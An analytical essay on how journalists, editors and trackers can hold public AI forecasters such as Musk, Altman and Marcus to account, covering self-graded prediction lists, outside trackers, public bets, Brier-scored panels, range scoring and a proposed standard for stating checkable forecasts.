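
The closest evidence does not settle what missed dates do to trust. Gallup found that more Americans in 2026 than in 2025 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, although several predictions of rapid change had failed in between. This counts against the idea that missed dates have made the public stop worrying, but people can worry about AI and still distrust the company heads who make predictions about it. Engagious's conservative participants found the executives' warnings unconvincing, but Engagious did not test whether the executives' earlier predictions were the reason.

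To test this properly, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a prediction's due date and compare their trust in a forecaster who missed with their trust in one who was right. They would also need to ask who had heard about the outcome, since a miss that nobody notices can't reduce trust. Musk's "for sure" claim about superintelligence is a convenient case, because researchers have until 31 December to run the first survey.

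## Ways to hold public forecasters to account

On 31 August 2026, four months before his "for sure" deadline for superintelligence, Elon Musk posted a later one. He wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared this with Musk's guess from April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, and concluded that Musk had quietly moved the date back two years. The claims differ a little, since the new one leaves out work that involves "shaping atoms", but any reporter who repeated it could have asked what happened to the 2024 prediction.

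### Why a bold date costs little

Marcus complains that reporters rarely question forecasters about their predictions. That week *The Information* had repeated Musk's predictions about a billion humanoid robots without evaluating them. In an interview with *TIME*, Sam Altman said that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence. Marcus recalls that thirteen months earlier Altman was saying GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. The two remarks don't quite contradict each other, but a prepared interviewer would have asked about them.

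Marcus credits Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist* with challenging Musk, and Ronan Farrow of *The New Yorker* with challenging Altman. He could also have named *The Information*, which had checked Dario Amodei's prediction about code in 2025, and *Quartz*, which has published a piece on Musk's worst predictions. Marcus gives examples but no count, so his article can't show how rare such checks are.

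Marcus thinks Musk makes these predictions because they push up Tesla's share price. That is plausible, since investors will pay more for a carmaker they think is about to sell robots. But Marcus doesn't show that any particular prediction moved the price, and Musk may believe each date he gives.

The media also seem to prefer overconfident experts. In *Expert Political Judgment*, his 2005 study of 284 experts, Philip Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. He also found that people who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many. A single big idea makes a clear story for television, which may be why the worse forecasters got more airtime. Fame might also make people overconfident, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations.

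Sceptics benefit from sounding certain too. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu, whose strict check of Ray Kurzweil's predictions produced the score of 7%, examines a widely cited critic of AI. Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company", but Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Because Zitron gave no date, a defender could say that the prediction will still come true. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says the surest way to gain a following is to take positions that "leave no room for doubt". The attention that extreme views attract then encourages people to become more extreme.

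A failed prediction does not always end a forecaster's career. The biologist Paul Ehrlich said in 1971 that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. In 2015 he was still giving interviews about overpopulation, and said his language would now be "even more apocalyptic".

Speakers have less to gain from bold predictions when more people check them. As an invented example, suppose a speaker gains 10 points of publicity by predicting a bold date, which has a 20% chance of being right, and loses 20 points if the press exposes a miss. If reporters expose a quarter of misses, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × 20 = 4 points, so the speaker gains overall by making the prediction. If reporters exposed more than 62.5% of misses, the same speaker with the same beliefs would do better not to make it.

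Under American securities law, a speaker who makes a sincere or vague forecast for a company usually has little to fear from being wrong. The law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important. But under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a listed company's forecast if the company labelled it as forward-looking and gave a meaningful warning of what could make it wrong. Even without a warning, they must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The act creates no duty to update a forecast, and courts often dismiss vague optimism as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on. The act's protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public or stop the government from bringing its own case.

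### Marcus's own record

Marcus is also known for his public claims about AI, so his record deserves the same check. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 blog posts Marcus had published since May 2022 and scored them against the evidence up to 2 March 2026. Marcus did best on specific, technical criticisms of AI systems.

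A serious weakness of the audit is that Claude and ChatGPT did the scoring. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that no person had verified the verdicts and that asking language models to judge claims about language models is circular. Commenters also pointed out that each claim was scored separately. Someone can use many safe claims about chatbots' mistakes to support one grand claim that the industry will collapse, and still get a high score if that claim is wrong.

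Marcus's best-known predictions have a mixed record. His forecast for the end of 2025 came true, but his dismissal of AI mathematicians now looks wrong. His complaint about the press doesn't depend on his own accuracy, though, because anyone can check whether an article mentions the dates a speaker has predicted before.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

The simplest method is for forecasters to set a date for grading their own predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has done this since 2018. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades each one as a hit, partial or miss, with a one-line reason. Benaich's team promises never to edit the original wording.

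By the 2026 edition the team had graded 69 predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its success rate was 48% if only hits count, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. How partials are counted matters much more in some years than in others. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partials and three misses, so the team scored either 20% or 45%.

Many of the predictions that Benaich's team got wrong came true later. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US–China trade war within a year. That took until about 2022, a lateness ratio of roughly 4. One excuse Tetlock heard from experts whose forecasts had failed was that they were "just off on timing". Benaich's team gives the same explanation but, to its credit, still counts these predictions as misses.

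Some of its other grades are too high, but the full list, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, includes enough detail for readers to dispute them.

| Prediction | The team's grade | What the team reported | Stricter verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: a small image model matches the best one with a tenth of its parameters | Hit | A model with about a fifth as many "almost matched" it | Not met |
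| 2023: an AI-generated song reaches the US top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024 | Hit | One song had "already" done it, and another reached number 27 in Germany | Not met |
| 2023: authorities investigate a generative AI media company over the 2024 US election | Partial | "Not yet, but there's still time" | Not yet due |
| 2025: opposition to data centres sways some of the 2026 US elections | Partial | The elections had not happened yet | Not yet due |

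Changing the first two grades would lower the strict rate only from 48% to 45%. The lack of probabilities is a bigger problem, because without them nobody can tell how good a 48% hit rate is. It would be excellent if Benaich's team had predicted a series of long shots and thought each had an even chance, but poor if the team had been 90% sure every time.

The team also breaks its own rule that every prediction must be checkable. One of its nine predictions for 2027 appears on the scorecard as "AGI 2027", with no definition.

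Other forecasters grade themselves in more detail. Rodney Brooks does so every January, and the AI Futures Project has done so since publishing *AI 2027*. They all have an interest in getting good grades, so the reasoning behind each grade is the most useful thing they publish.

### Outside trackers

An outsider has less reason to be lenient, but can still distort the record by choosing which claims to include. The website behind Boys Who Cried AI is now called The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). Its only two statuses are "closed (falsified)" and "open", so it has no category for predictions that came true. The site's name makes this focus clear, but nobody can work out a success rate from its records.

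The archive also stretches some statements so that they count as failures. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The archive gave this a deadline of 2021 and marked it false. It also lists Mark Zuckerberg's remark that beating people at seeing, hearing and general cognition was "one of our goals" for the next five to ten years, although stating a goal is not the same as predicting that it will be met.

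AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does much better. For each claim it shows the grading rule, archived copies of the sources and a dated history of the verdicts. On 4 September it listed eleven claims. Of the five with a final verdict, one was a hit and four were misses. This 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site picks "the loudest public predictions".

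Readers can check the Ledger's work, and three of its five verdicts have problems:

- It graded Geoffrey Hinton's claim about radiologists as due in 2021, although he had added that it might take ten years. It also asked whether AI had displaced radiologists, when he had said that AI would do better than they do. The claim still fails on a broad reading, but not for the Ledger's reason.
- It marked Altman's claim about AI agents joining the workforce as a miss. He wrote only that they "may" do so, which cannot be scored.
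- It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In fact he thought this unlikely.

The last of these comes from a disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded Yudkowsky's probability as 16% and his own as 8%. When AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both poor. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for being less wrong, but a forecast of 16% is hard to call a hit.

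A tracker can avoid this by recording the probability beside the claim. It should also leave overly vague claims ungraded, as the AI Prophecy Index (2025) says it does, and give a reason when it removes a claim. The Ledger's list shrank from twelve claims in mid-August to eleven in September.

### Bets

Two people who bet on a prediction must agree in advance on what would settle their argument. Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet $10,000 each in 2002 through the Long Bets Foundation, with the winnings going to charity. Three judges will each hold two-hour typed conversations with a computer and three people. For Kurzweil to win, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges will also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three people.

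These terms are much harder to meet than those of a test based on a few minutes of chat, so Kurzweil can't win the bet just by pointing to a popular chatbot. It remains open until the end of 2029.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a broader bet on 30 December 2024. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and writing Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help. The loser will give money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage.

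The odds imply that Brundage thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. If *p* is his probability of winning, he breaks even when 2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 10/11. Marcus only needed to think his own chance was better than about 9%. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

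The money is a weaker test than it seems, however, because both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever won, and the loser only gives up the choice of charity to the winner. They probably care more about their reputations.

The judges have not yet ruled on the bet, and they will have a lot to decide. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved was "approximately zero", but he has an obvious interest in that view. One task requires Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no human involvement. After Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus stressed in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge had guided the work for months. With that much guidance, the proof wouldn't count towards the task, though Marcus didn't mention the bet.

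Even the more mechanical task of turning published proofs into a form that computers can check needed clarifying after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. AI must now convert all 20 papers, using only mathematics already in a computer-readable library or close to it. Such details are much easier to agree on in the first month than in the last.

Christiano also made the useful suggestion of saying beforehand how much a result should change people's trust. He originally wrote that people who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if Christiano won. These figures are the ratios of their probabilities. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal twice the chance that Christiano did (16/8 = 2), while Christiano gave a slightly higher chance to no gold medal (92/84 ≈ 1.1). Christiano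 later softened this because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

The main weakness of bets is that nobody has to accept one. Marcus's $100,000 offer to Musk had grown to $500,000 by 2022 (Wadhwa and Marcus, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Marcus later offered $1 million against Musk's 2024 prediction, and he recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that a technology investor quickly offered to raise it to $10 million. He offered another $1 million in 2026. By his account, Musk didn't respond to either million-dollar offer. Refusing a bet doesn't prove that someone is bluffing, since people may dislike gambling or have better uses for their time, and even $10 million is trivial to the richest person in the world. But a speaker who says "for sure" should at least be willing to write down the terms.

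### Scored panels and ranges

Forecasting panels avoid vague wording by giving everyone the same question, deadline and rules. Tetlock's team entered a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities and received Brier scores, which the team used to identify the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks its own panel similar questions about AI.

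A panel's forecasts give journalists something to compare a company head's predictions with, though they don't hold the company head to account directly. It would help more if company heads answered the same questions as the panel. Someone who tells a podcast that AGI is two years away could enter a probability on the panel's website the same day, using the panel's definition of AGI.

Panels can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. An editor should therefore present a panel's median as another forecast, not as the truth against which to judge the speaker.

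Most people, including experts, have little practice putting numbers on their beliefs. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini built an online quiz that tests readers' overconfidence about AI. For each question, readers give the probability that GPT-4 would answer correctly, then find out whether it did. The scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. An interviewer could take the quiz in a lunch break, though predicting what an existing model can do is much easier than predicting what an unbuilt one will do.

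For predicting a date, a range is often better than a single probability. A speaker might say there is an 80% chance that an event will come between 2028 and 2034. A grader can score this by taking the width of the range in years and, if the event falls outside it, adding ten times the number of years by which it missed. Lower scores are better. The multiplier depends on the stated confidence, and for a 90% range it is 20.

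| 80% range | Event comes in 2030 | Event comes in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2034 | 6 | 6 + (10 × 2) = 26 |
| 2027 to 2050 | 23 | 23 |

The narrow range scores better than the wide one if it is right and worse if it is wrong, so forecasters can't get a good score by making every range very wide. The drawback is that the final score has to wait for the event. If the event hasn't happened by 2034, the first forecaster's score is still unknown and can only get worse.

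### Logs of changed views

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and a public log lets others see when and why. Litt is one of the clearest examples. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. Litt would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won, so he presumably thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning.

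He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced that its new model had produced significant results on several long-standing problems. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he explained his mistakes. He had been right that the models lacked some abilities that mathematicians use, but they acquired some of those abilities more easily than he expected and did not need others, because their superhuman knowledge compensated. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models were good at only a narrow part of mathematics.

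This is much more useful than just "I was wrong", because other forecasters learn which assumption to re-examine. When he conceded, Litt said that AI had still not written such a paper but that he expected it to do so very soon. A grader should therefore record the concession but wait for the paper before giving a verdict.

A forecaster can also use a log to avoid ever being marked wrong, by moving each date just before it falls due. If a speaker replaces a 2026 date with 2028 in the autumn of 2026, the log should keep both dates, and the first should still be graded on 31 December 2026. Updates deserve credit only if they make the later forecasts more accurate.

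### A standard for speakers and editors

These practices can fit into a few sentences. Suppose the head of an imaginary software company says, "In a few years, AI will have wiped out call-centre jobs." Nobody could grade this, but the speaker could turn it into a forecast that anyone can check:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | The number of customer service representatives in the United States, as published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics |
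| Date | The count for May 2029, compared with the count for May 2026 |
| Probability | 60% that it falls by at least 10%, 25% that it falls by at least 30%, and 5% that it falls by at least 60% |
| Reasons | AI can already answer routine questions, and call centres can shrink quickly because many workers leave each year |
| Review date | Each time the bureau publishes a new count, with a final grade when the 2029 figure comes out |

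The new version is less dramatic because the speaker had to decide what "wiped out" means and now doubts it will happen. It also leaves out the cause. The speaker may believe that AI will be the main reason for any fall, but a recession or a move of jobs abroad could produce the same number, and economists might argue about the cause for years. It is better to grade the forecast on the count and discuss the cause separately.

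Giving three probabilities also lets the speaker get credit for being close without a "partial" grade, which would require someone to decide what "close" means. If the count falls by 15%, the first event has happened and the other two have not, so the average Brier score is (0.4² + 0.25² + 0.05²) / 3, or about 0.08. If it falls by 35%, the average is 0.24.

In a live interview nobody has time to write all this down, but a few questions cover most of it:

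- What exactly would we see if you were right?
- What is the last date on which it could still happen as you describe?
- How likely is it, as a percentage?
- Is this a forecast, or a target for your staff?
- Do you mean that AI will be able to do this, or that people will actually be using it?
- What did you predict about this before, and what happened?
- What would make you change your mind before the date?
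- Do you gain if people believe you?

If the speaker won't give a percentage, the interviewer can ask which of two bets they would prefer. One pays out if the prediction comes true, and the other pays out if a ball drawn from a bag of 70 red and 30 blue balls is red. Someone who prefers the bag thinks the prediction has less than a 70% chance.

Beside the prediction, an editor should print:

- the exact words, including any "may", "could" or "probably"
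- the due date, and the definition if the speaker gave one
- the speaker's last prediction on the subject and its verdict
- the speaker's financial interest
- an independent forecast of the same event, or the nearest available one

The editor should also put the due date in the newsroom calendar and publish the result as prominently as the prediction. For Musk's post of August 2026, the note might read: "This prediction is due by 31 December 2027. Musk gave no probability. In 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, which did not happen. His companies sell AI. The median expert on a large forecasting panel expects a similar milestone in 2050, if it comes this century."

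### Objections

A probability such as "25%" may give a false impression of precision, as if someone had measured something, when the speaker has only a hunch. Speakers can reduce this risk by using round numbers and saying how they arrived at them. Saying "a real chance" instead would express the same hunch more vaguely. Numbers also contain useful information. Jeffrey Friedman, Tetlock and their colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of forecasts from the intelligence agency's tournament and found that rounding the probabilities to a few broad categories, like those that analysts express in words, made them less accurate. That result comes mostly from questions about the next year or so, and the difference between 25% and 30% probably means little for AGI in 2040.

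Editors may fear that fewer people will read "executive sees 25% chance of large fall in call-centre jobs" than "AI will wipe out call centres". They are probably right, and a competitor may run the second headline. But the note about Musk is about sixty words long and can go below a lively article without changing it. A speaker's record can also make a good story, as The Information showed with its column on Amodei.

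The most worrying objection is that grading could make careful experts stop talking. Honest experts who give dates and probabilities will sometimes look foolish, while people who say only that AI "could" change everything never will. If the experts go quiet, the public will hear more of these vague claims.

Graders can reduce this danger by judging people on many forecasts instead of one, and by not treating a 20% forecast as a failure when the event doesn't happen. They can also reserve the full standard for people with money or power at stake, and exempt a scientist's offhand answer at a public lecture. An expert who knows very little about the timing can say so in numbers, for example by giving AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2070. If someone makes a bold, vague claim and refuses to clarify it, the editor can print "declined to give a date or a probability" beside it, so that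 being vague also counts against them.
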